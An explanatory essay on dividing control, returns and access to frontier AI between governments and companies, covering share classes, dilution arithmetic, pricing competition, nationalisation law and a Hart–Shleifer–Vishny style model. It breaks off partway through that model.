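# Public ownership and private operation of frontier AI: dividing control, returns and access between governments and companies

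## What owning a frontier AI system means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the companies and computing that produce them. Private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build and run most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

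In 2026, politicians, companies and scholars proposed ways for the public to own part of the AI industry, run some of it, or at least secure access to it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would put half of every large AI company into a government fund. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

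If the public owned half the shares in an AI company, it would receive half of whatever the company pays its shareholders, which for a young company may be nothing for years. It might also have a say in what the company builds, depending on the class of shares it held. The shares would not entitle it to use the company's models, just as airline shareholders still have to buy tickets to fly.

### Control, returns and access

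The word "ownership" covers separate rights, which different people can hold. Control rights are the power to decide what a company or an AI system does. Cash-flow rights, or "returns" for short, are the claim to a company's profits and the value of its shares. Access is the ability to use an AI system on known terms, whoever owns it.

In many everyday arrangements, control, returns and access belong to different people. In much of the United States, investors own the local electricity company and keep its profits, but a state commission that owns none of it approves its prices and so has much of the control. Holders of non-voting shares have a claim to a company's money but no say in how it is run. A reader can borrow a book from a public library without owning it or earning anything from it.

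Control is the hardest of these to pin down because no contract can cover everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on this point. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. Economists call this residual control, the right to decide everything that no contract or law has already settled, and for Grossman and Hart it is more or less what ownership means. The right is also worth money, because a printer who owns the press can refuse the extra run and so can charge more for agreeing to it.

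A government that buys AI services is in the publisher's position. It can specify a price, a number of users and a level of reliability in the contract, but it will not foresee every question. The company decides whatever neither the contract nor the law settles, such as whether to withdraw an old model that a hospital has built its records system around, or whether to release a new one that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers.

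Grossman and Hart add that control is never absolute. A firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that secures a loan, and an owner keeps only those rights that the government has not taken away. Government limits matter more for AI than they did for printing presses. A government can gain control without buying anything, by passing a law about something that earlier contracts didn't mention.

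Owners' returns are residual too. Most people who deal with a company, such as staff, lenders and landlords, agree on their payment in advance. Fama and Jensen (1983) describe the remaining risk, the difference between what comes in and what the organisation has promised to pay out, as falling on those who contract for the net cash flows. In a company, those are the shareholders, who get whatever is left over, which may be enormous or nothing.

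The legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani treat companies' ownership structures as different ways of dividing control from cash flow. Founders want control because they believe in a plan that others may doubt, and investors want protection against founders who turn out to be wrong or self-serving. As an investor, the public would want the same protection. Unlike most ordinary investors, though, citizens may care more about using the technology, or about its safety, than about the return on the shares.

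### What there is to own

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model responds well, and from then on they determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Weights are unlike most industrial property because a thief or a government can take a copy and leave the owner's copy untouched.

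Running the weights requires data centres, buildings full of specialised chips where companies train models and answer users' requests. AI companies do not necessarily own them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). As with the printing press, residual control over leased machines stays with their owner. A state that took over such a company would inherit its leases and the obligation to pay rent.

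Nobody can own the staff who build a frontier AI system. Grossman and Hart define a firm as the assets it owns. In their example, whether an insurance agent is an employee or independent depends on who owns the client list. This definition only partly fits an AI company. An engineer who resigns has to leave behind the weights and code, which the company owns, but takes the knowledge of how to build the next model. Because new models replace old ones within months, a buyer who got the weights but lost the researchers would soon own an outdated system.

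Most proposals for public ownership concern shares in the AI company. The company, not its shareholders, owns the weights, signs the leases and employs the staff. Even a very large shareholding does not give its owner the right to copy the weights.

### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has 100 common shares and someone holds 10 of them, that person has a tenth of the claim on its profits. Shareholders make money when the company distributes profit to them as a dividend or when they sell their shares for more than they paid. Saylor Academy's *Types of Stock*, a teaching text, warns that common shareholders have no guaranteed dividend and are generally paid last if the company goes bankrupt.

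Common shares usually also carry votes on a short list of matters, above all who sits on the board of directors, but not on the company's day-to-day decisions. The board chooses and supervises the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everyone else, as Anthropic sets out in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A public shareholder who wanted a model delayed would have to elect directors who agreed, and those directors would have to persuade or replace the chief executive. A shareholder with exactly half the votes can block a proposal that needs a majority, but cannot pass one if every other shareholder votes against it.

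All of this assumes that each share has one vote, and companies are free to arrange things differently. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, is about as clear an example as one could ask for of control and returns coming apart. Anthropic has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
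| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, same as A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company | Elects a majority of the board | None |
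| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Class F and Class T stock consist of a single share each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N, and that Class A shares can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. A government could buy every Class A share on the market and still be outvoted whenever the founders agreed among themselves. Even if it also obtained the founders' special share, the trust would still choose most of the directors.

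Anthropic's voting structure is elaborate, but unequal votes are common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A description of a 50% stake is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class.

### Public listing and dilution

In finance, a "public company" is one whose shares anybody can buy on a stock exchange. The term does not refer to state ownership. A company usually becomes public through an initial public offering (IPO), which the US markets regulator's glossary entry *Initial Public Offering (IPO)* defines as the point when a company first sells its shares to the public.

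In an IPO, the company receives the money from any new shares it issues, while existing shareholders who sell their shares keep the proceeds. Anthropic (2026) completed its IPO in November, selling about 1.10 billion new shares at $83 each and receiving $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold another 23.6 million. The company also sold 313 million non-voting Class N shares privately, for $26.0 billion, to seven technology companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

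Although the IPO was large, its buyers got only about 6% of Anthropic. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At $83 each, that implies roughly 18 billion shares.

New shares shrink everyone else's fraction of the company, an effect called dilution. Take a company with 100 shares, the starting point that the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* uses in its critique of the Sanders bill. If the company creates 50 new shares and gives them to the government, the government has 50 out of 150, which is a third. To reach half it needs 100 new shares, one for each that already exists. In general, if there are N existing shares and the newcomer receives x new ones, the newcomer's fraction is f = x/(N + x). Solving for x gives

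x = N × f/(1 − f)

so the newcomer needs f/(1 − f) new shares for each existing one. For a 50% stake that is 1. For a 5% stake it is about 0.053. Every earlier holder keeps 1 − f of the fraction they had before.

Whether dilution makes earlier shareholders poorer depends on what the company gets for the new shares. Anthropic's IPO and private sale cut its earlier shareholders' fraction by about 8%, but the company took in more than $117 billion, so they owned a smaller fraction of a company with more money. A company that gives shares away gets nothing to offset the dilution. On Anthropic's IPO figures, if nothing else about the business changed, a free 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion and would lower the value of each share from $83 to about $79. A free 50% stake would be worth $750 billion and would lower each share's value to $41.50.

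Later share sales can dilute the government's stake. A government with 100 of a company's 200 shares owns half, but if the company then sells 20 new shares to investors, the government owns about 45%. AI companies raise money often, so a fixed number of shares would represent a shrinking part of the company unless the law or the contract provided for topping up the government's stake.

### The arrangements side by side

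Governments can do more than buy shares. They can nationalise a company, taking it into state ownership, and either run it themselves or leave its managers in place. They can hold a golden share, which lets them veto named decisions but carries little or no claim to profit. They can run an AI service alongside the private ones, known as a public option, or require private companies to serve everyone on fair terms. Companies can also make commitments of their own, such as a windfall clause, under which they agree in advance to give away a set share of profits above some very high level.

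The table gives the usual position under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who receives the returns | Who may use the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private operation | The company's board and managers, within the law | Private shareholders | Customers, on the company's terms |
| State operation | A government body | The treasury, which also bears the losses | Whomever the government admits |
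| State veto | The company, except where the government can block a decision | Private shareholders | Customers, on the company's terms, unless the veto covers release |
| Voting stake | A board that the government helps to elect | Government and private shareholders, in proportion | Customers, on the company's terms |
| Non-voting stake | The private holders of the votes | Government and private shareholders, in proportion | Customers, on the company's terms |
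| Public option | The government for its own service, companies for theirs | The treasury for the public service, shareholders for the rest | Anyone eligible for the public service, plus the companies' customers |
| Access duty | The company, except on the terms that the law fixes | Private shareholders, within any limit on prices | Everyone the duty covers, on known terms |
| Company pledge | The company, within its promise | Shareholders, and whomever the pledge names | Customers, on the company's terms, unless the pledge covers access |

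Real deals combine several ways of dividing control and returns. *When Should Control Be Shared?*, an article on the theory of joint ownership, points out that contractual vetoes and board votes can be used in various combinations, and that shared ownership alone is an imprecise way to share control over several different decisions. The US government already combines such mechanisms in other industries. The Congressional Research Service lists equity investments, loans, partnerships, revenue sharing and voting rights among the mechanisms that federal agencies have used with private firms, in sectors such as semiconductors and critical minerals.

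Neither kind of shareholding changes the last column. A government with enough votes could press the board to offer schools cheap access, for example, but it would have to win that decision like any other, perhaps against shareholders who would lose money. Even state operation doesn't guarantee citizens access, because a government may decide to keep its best system for its own agencies.

Transferring control also has a drawback, whoever ends up with it. In Grossman and Hart's model, a firm that buys its supplier gains the power to intervene in the supplier's business, which gives the supplier's manager less reason to invest effort in it. The buyer cannot solve this by promising to intervene only when it would help, because residual rights are by definition those that nobody could specify in advance. Grossman and Hart were writing about private firms, but the problem also applies to a government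 that takes a controlling stake in an AI company and promises to use it only in emergencies, because the government would decide what counts as an emergency.

Moving away from private operation requires a reason, because companies normally set their own prices and choose their own customers. Those choices become a public question when customers cannot do without the product and have nowhere else to get it.

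## When private owners can dictate the price and terms of AI

The owner of the only bridge into a town can charge what it likes and turn away anyone it dislikes. Toll-booth control is this power over the price and terms of something that others cannot do without. The worry that AI companies will acquire it usually runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will become necessary for work and public life.
2. Only a few companies will be able to supply it.
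3. Customers will not be able to switch easily.
4. The owners can therefore keep much of the gain from AI and exclude whomever they like.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that because AI is an input into other work as well as a product, its leading suppliers could come to control much of the world's "cognitive labor force". They could harm a firm by cutting it off, or cause something like a national strike by cutting off a whole country. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome, and adds that it depends on how easily and cheaply other companies can catch up with the leaders. By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence on how easily they can do so.

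### Needing AI and needing the best AI

A private owner can dictate the price and terms of AI only if customers need its model in particular. A law firm might be unable to work without AI, much as it cannot work without electricity, and still not care which company supplies it.

Some customers probably need the best AI models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a test that covers only the fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They write that the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top public model, is already too high to justify for many tasks. If they are right, most offices could manage with a cheaper model.

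Programmers can easily switch between AI models. The software developer Simon Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the day it went on sale in October 2026 by pointing an existing tool at Moonshot's web address (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Half of the developers surveyed for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) already used both closed models, which only the owner can run, and open ones, whose weights anybody can download.

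Switching is harder for other customers. A hospital that has tested one model on its own records would have to test any replacement too. A personal assistant that has handled someone's email and finances for years is even harder to replace, because a rival's assistant would start without that history. The third step of the argument is therefore weak for programmers today, but it may become stronger as people rely on one company's system for more of their daily lives.

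### Why so few companies can supply it

Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, the computer scientist Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He adds that the necessary computing power is increasingly scarce and that a few closed companies employ many of the best researchers. Universities that produced much of the underlying science can barely get access to the results. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models.

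Economies of scale make the problem worse. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a company with many customers can cover that cost with less revenue from each. A small company also cannot rely on a local market, as a small brewery might, because large companies can serve almost any country over the internet.

After training a model, a company still pays for chips and electricity each time somebody uses it. The difference between the price and this running cost is the mark-up, which has to cover training, research and salaries before the company makes a profit.

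### How a cheaper rival caps the price

Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to check a set of accounts. The best model's work is worth $10 to the firm and costs its owner $2 to run. With no alternative, the firm would pay up to $10, so the owner's mark-up could reach $8.

Now a rival offers a slightly weaker model. Its work is worth only $8, because the firm's staff have to fix a few more mistakes, but it costs $1 to run and the rival sells it for $1. The firm comes out $7 ahead by using it. The owner of the best model has to leave the firm at least as well off, so it can charge no more than $3, and its mark-up falls from $8 to $1. In general,

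highest price for the best model = rival's price + (value of the best model's work − value of the rival's work)

The rival caps the owner's price just by being available, even if its model is worse and few customers choose it. But the cap is high wherever small differences in quality are worth a lot. If a bank values the best model's search for security holes at $500 and the rival's at $300, the owner can charge $201 for the same $2 of computing. The cap also rises if the rival keeps its own price high, which is one reason downloadable models matter. Many companies can sell the same downloadable model if its licence allows it, and competition pushes its price towards the running cost.

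The same arithmetic shows why competition might not last. If training the best model cost $3 billion, its owner would need to sell 3 billion tasks at a mark-up of $1 to recover that cost before a newer model replaced it. At a mark-up of $8, it would need to sell 375 million. Low mark-ups are good for customers, but fewer companies can survive on them, and those that do may then be able to charge more.

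### Prices and gaps in late 2026

A real version of the example appeared in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a new edition of its Intelligence Index. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company also reported the average price a customer would pay for each model to do one of the tasks.

| Model | Developer | Score | Price per task |
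| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |

Anyone who chose Opus 5.5 over Sol paid nearly $9 more per task for three extra points. Some customers evidently thought it worth the money, so Anthropic had pricing power over them. Everyone else had a good alternative at about an eighth of the price.

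Leads were also short-lived. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a newer Google model had passed Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had passed both to rank second, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

OpenAI's prices over the autumn suggest that it was testing how much it could charge. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI was charging two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index at the time, although Astra needed far fewer tokens for coding. In November, OpenAI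 priced Astra's successor 20% lower. On the same day it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI would have had little reason to undercut its own models if its power to set prices were secure.

Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. But in August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model.

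The lag between the best closed models and downloadable ones is probably the most useful single measure of toll-booth control, because it shows roughly how long an owner can charge for an ability that nobody else offers freely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each leading open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. From Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 onward, most of the major open models in the comparison were between two and six months behind when they came out, with no obvious trend.

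Three months is at the optimistic end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look better than it is. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or held-out answers in October, the best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

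Even on the pessimistic figures, an owner can charge high prices for a given ability for less than a year. Interconnects describes buyers paying for the best model until an open one can do the task, after which the cost drops sharply. By then, the best closed models are being used for more valuable tasks. High prices are therefore temporary for any one task, but a customer who always needs the newest model will keep paying them.

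Open models have weaknesses as a safeguard. Running one takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, and Mozilla found that the share of developers' projects reaching everyday use was 12 percentage points lower with open models than with closed ones. The supply also depends on companies such as Moonshot and Amazon choosing to give their weights away, and they could withhold future models, even though they cannot take back those people have already downloaded.

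### Whether a company losing money can collect a toll

OpenAI's finances do not look much like those of a company that can dictate its prices. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, more than Anthropic has lost in its whole history. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection of yearly sales from recent business, was $50 billion at the end of November. It had hardly changed in two months, after growing 50% between the second and third quarters.

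A loss alone is weak evidence that an AI company can't dictate prices. A company can sell a task for $3, spend $2 running it, and still lose billions because it is training the next model. Its customers would be paying a mark-up even though the company made no overall profit. A company might also accept losses now to win customers it hopes to charge more later, which works only if they can't leave when the price goes up.

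Insiders blamed the slowdown on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and on customers who were not increasing their spending. Yet Artificial Analysis had just ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world. If the owner of a model that good can't get its customers to spend more, those customers have alternatives.

Anthropic comes closer to dictating price and terms. Its business customers kept paying premium prices in the summer of 2026 despite a backlash over cost and restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But this is ordinary commercial success for now, because Anthropic's advantage seems to come from having better models, and it would lose that advantage if a competitor overtook it.

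A company can use its terms to exclude people whether or not it makes money. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers objected and Anthropic backed down. Customers who don't know about a restriction like this can't shop around to avoid it, as they could with a bad price.

Restrictions can also be sensible. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially planned to give Astra's strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, after concluding that the model had reached a "critical" level of risk. Competition is unlikely to help a user whom OpenAI turns away on these grounds, because other careful companies would probably do the same. Even if the user had a good reason for wanting access, the company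 would still decide whether to accept it.

### Models that nobody outside can buy

A private owner can exclude customers completely by not selling a model at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and others want to stop training new ones.

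A cheaper rival cannot cap the price of a model that is not for sale. Raschka's 93-day figure does not cover such models either, because it measures the lag behind the best model on public sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Some people see a compromise in which companies keep the models and sell products made with them, for instance in science and mathematics. Customers could then buy results but could not choose which questions the models work on. A company could also keep the most lucrative uses for itself and compete with its former customers.

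Internal models can also weaken competition among the models on sale. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, AI agent work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These are some of the inputs to building the next model. If a better private model helps its owner build a better successor, the owner's lead could grow with each generation, and competitors would have no product to study or copy.

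Some models go unreleased for reasons other than advantage. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, and Model 2 improved less than some earlier generations did. The insiders want to hold models back for safety rather than advantage. They told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first and release too much. A law that forced companies to open up their best models would end the exclusion but might cause the harm these employees are trying to prevent.

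An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility includes how it uses models itself. But outsiders have little way of checking, and they cannot tell whether a model is being held back because it is dangerous or because it is useful.

### The case for private operation

The autumn's price cuts are the best argument for leaving AI in private ownership. Several companies were spending heavily to overtake one another, and customers got better models for less money. A single owner, public or private, would probably have had little reason to cut the price of the same performance by 85% in eleven weeks.

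Private owners also risk their own money. OpenAI's investors, not taxpayers, have paid for its losses. Meta's shareholders have absorbed more than $80 billion in operating losses at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, on a bet that has so far failed. A government making the same bet would have needed to tax or borrow to fund it. This advantage lasts only as long as the government lets AI companies fail, and some people already want the state to take over failed ones.

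Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a political case for private AI in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power, achieved by giving everyone "superintelligence", AI that surpasses human ability. For example, he thinks a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win a bad case, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He sees danger in a few people, companies or governments having superintelligence to themselves, and says the "most dangerous scenario" is that leading companies train powerful models and do not share them.

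The lawyer example weakens the case for private operation more than Zuckerberg allows. Winning a lawsuit depends on having a better lawyer than the other side. A model three months behind the latest one may be nearly as good at checking accounts but still lose to it in court. The value gap in the price formula is then very large, so the owner of the best model can charge a high price. Zuckerberg concedes something similar elsewhere in the essay, where he says even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model.

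Meta proposes to offer a free version of its AI to billions of people and auction extra computing to those who want more. Zuckerberg writes that the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct computing to whatever people collectively find most valuable. The software consultant Jeremy Daly counters in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that an auction gives computing to whoever pays most, and that a free assistant that plans recipes is hardly the same kind of access as the computing needed to discover a drug or fight a major lawsuit. Meta would also decide how much computing to auction, and a seller can raise the price by offering less.

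Daly's broader complaint is that billions of people using agents on Meta's machines, under Meta's rules, would be more dependent than before: "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." Zuckerberg replies in the essay that Meta will resume releasing some models openly and that its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for each release. Open release does put those models beyond Meta's control. The directors are a weaker protection because, as Daly points out, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and so controls who the directors are.

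Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. It can therefore afford to give AI away, but users might give up their attention and personal data in return, which a price comparison would not include.

Zuckerberg also describes how the balance could collapse if an AI system improved itself and found a way to get a hundred times more out of the same computing. Its owner could then outmatch everyone else combined. Competitors would no longer be only a few months behind, so nothing would cap the price. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies would reach this point together, and wants Meta and others to build enough computing to keep most of it working for ordinary people. Daly responds that a handful of companies would still own the computers. Zuckerberg would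 be no happier with government ownership, because a state with the only superintelligence would also have no one to check it.

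## State operation of frontier AI

A government that wants to build and run frontier AI itself can nationalise a private company or start a project of its own.

Most of the proposals concern the United States and come from people who otherwise agree on little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave in the hands of oligarchs, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

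### Buying or seizing a company

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property only if it pays "just compensation". *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this rules out taking AI companies' shares without paying for them. It cites a case in which the Supreme Court found that New York had taken property merely by making a landlord accept a cable box on the roof. The post also argues that calling the seizure a tax would not avoid the compensation requirement, because the government could then take somebody's house and call that a tax too.

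A government that nationalizes a company normally compensates its owners at market value. At the price of its November share sale, Anthropic alone would cost $1.5 trillion. If the government borrowed that at 4%, it would pay $60 billion a year in interest, on top of the cost of chips and staff. It would own a valuable company in return, but the price would already reflect the profits investors expect from AI. Taxpayers would make money only if AI turned out to be more profitable than the market expected, so buying at full price makes sense mainly for a government that wants control.

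After readers took the October article for a bailout proposal, Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) suggested confiscating the companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". A court would probably order the government to pay the remaining $1.5 trillion. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers nationalisation very unlikely because paying the market price would cost trillions and confiscation would meet strong legal and political opposition.

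A government might save money by copying a company's weights and leaving the company alone, but companies treat weights as trade secrets, which may count as property. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's xAI claimed that California had taken its property by requiring it to disclose information about its training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret, and xAI appealed. A government that took the weights themselves could hardly argue that no trade secret was threatened.

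A president cannot simply order a hostile takeover, which would almost certainly need a vote in Congress. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized steel mills whose workers were about to strike. The government argued that the owners could claim compensation later, but the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, points to another possible obstacle, a 1945 law that lets a federal agency acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a statute authorises it.

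The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to fill government orders before others, according to the legal research group LawAI. Its wording also allows a president to compel companies to accept contracts and to allocate their services and facilities for national defence. Even then, a company's ownership would not change, and its own staff would do the work.

### Rescuing a company that fails

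A failing company is much cheaper to buy than a healthy one, and its owners are less likely to sue. The US government has rescued many failing companies. Harrell's examples include Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, in which a federal agency took a majority stake in 1984, and the carmaker GM during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Since the 1950s the government has usually planned to sell such stakes once the crisis passed. One exception is Amtrak, which Congress created in 1970 to keep passenger trains running when most private operators were heading for bankruptcy, and which still runs them.

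The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want something closer to Amtrak for AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that AI companies could do a lot of good and still never make a lasting profit, because of high training costs and free competing models. If investors lose patience, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic for good and split each into two parts:

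- **Research** would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, under the supervision of Congress.
- **Computing** would work like water or electricity, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution, and strict rules on how much to charge users and how much to invest.

Staff at the public laboratories would earn civil-service pay, and executives and investors would get no large exit payouts. The laboratories would take no advertising and train only on licensed data. They would also do fewer training runs, because they would not be duplicating a rival's work to impress investors.

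The comparison with national laboratories is complicated because contractors run most of the laboratories that the Department of Energy owns. At Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, a contractor employs the scientists and manages the research. This arrangement lets a laboratory pay more than the civil service does, an advantage that Schneier and Sanders would give up. It also gives the contractor some control, because the contractor decides whatever the contract leaves open until the government replaces it.

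Schneier and Sanders note that Congress already manages a research and development portfolio of about $200 billion, with frontier AI as a glaring gap. The sums in the AI industry are large even by that standard:

| Item | Amount | Multiple of the federal research portfolio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal research and development | $200 billion a year | 1 |
| AI infrastructure spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 | $420 billion | 2.1 |
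| OpenAI's operating losses, at the latest quarter's rate | $54 billion a year | 0.27 |
| Anthropic's disclosed future leases | $417 billion in total | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's value at its share sale | $1.5 trillion | 7.5 |

A public AI agency would not have to match the $420 billion, because much of that pays for data centres whose customers cover the cost over time, as they would under the utility plan. But covering OpenAI's losses alone would cost more than a quarter as much as the government spends on all research, including medicine and defence. The shares would be cheap because the business was losing money, and the state would take on those losses. The state could reduce the losses by training models less often, but it would risk falling behind.

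The plan also depends on the failure of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which has not happened. Three months after Schneier and Sanders published the plan, investors paid more than $90 billion for new Anthropic shares. OpenAI looks more vulnerable, but even if both companies failed, Google and Meta could keep funding AI from their advertising income, and the public laboratories would have to compete with them for staff and chips.

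### Starting a national project

A government could also build its own system without nationalising the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a version in which the state monopolises the computing power needed for the largest training runs. Shareholders would still own the private companies, but those companies could no longer train frontier models and would lose the most valuable part of their business.

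The usual model for state operation of frontier AI is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. According to Belfield, part of its money was kept in a secret account that the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress did not know about, and the project's head could claim scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that AI already has many commercial customers, which atomic weapons did not have in 1942. A government running a national AI project would take chips and researchers from the industry that supplies those customers, so it would have to serve them too or explain why they should go without.

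A state AI project would also have to keep spending to replace its models, whereas the Manhattan Project could stop once it had a working bomb. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 might draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

### When a private owner saves too much

This leaves open whether a government would run frontier AI better than a company does. The best-known economic test for whether a government should run a service itself or pay a contractor comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997). Its main example is prisons. A contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less qualified guards without breaking its contract, because no contract can describe everything that makes a prison safe.

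In their model, a manager can put effort into saving money or into improving quality. Public and private operation differ in who has residual control. A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval, while a public manager needs approval from the government, which cares about the harm the cuts do.

A simplified version with only savings shows how this works. Suppose that effort e costs the manager e and saves

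c(e) = 4√e

in millions of dollars. The saving also does harm that no contract can rule out, equal to a share h of the amount saved. If h is 0.25, every $4 saved does $1 of harm. Society's gain is the saving minus the harm and the effort, or 4(1 − h)√e − e.

A private owner keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm, so the owner maximises 4√e − e. Each extra unit of effort saves 2/√e and costs 1, so the owner stops at e = 4. The saving is then 8, the harm is 8h and the effort costs 4, which leaves society with

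8(1 − h) − 4

A public manager has to bargain with the government over the saving net of harm, 4(1 − h)√e. If the government cannot replace the manager, they split it equally. The manager therefore maximises 2(1 − h)√e − e and chooses e = (1 − h)². Society gets 4(1 − h)² minus the cost of the effort, which is

3(1 − h)²

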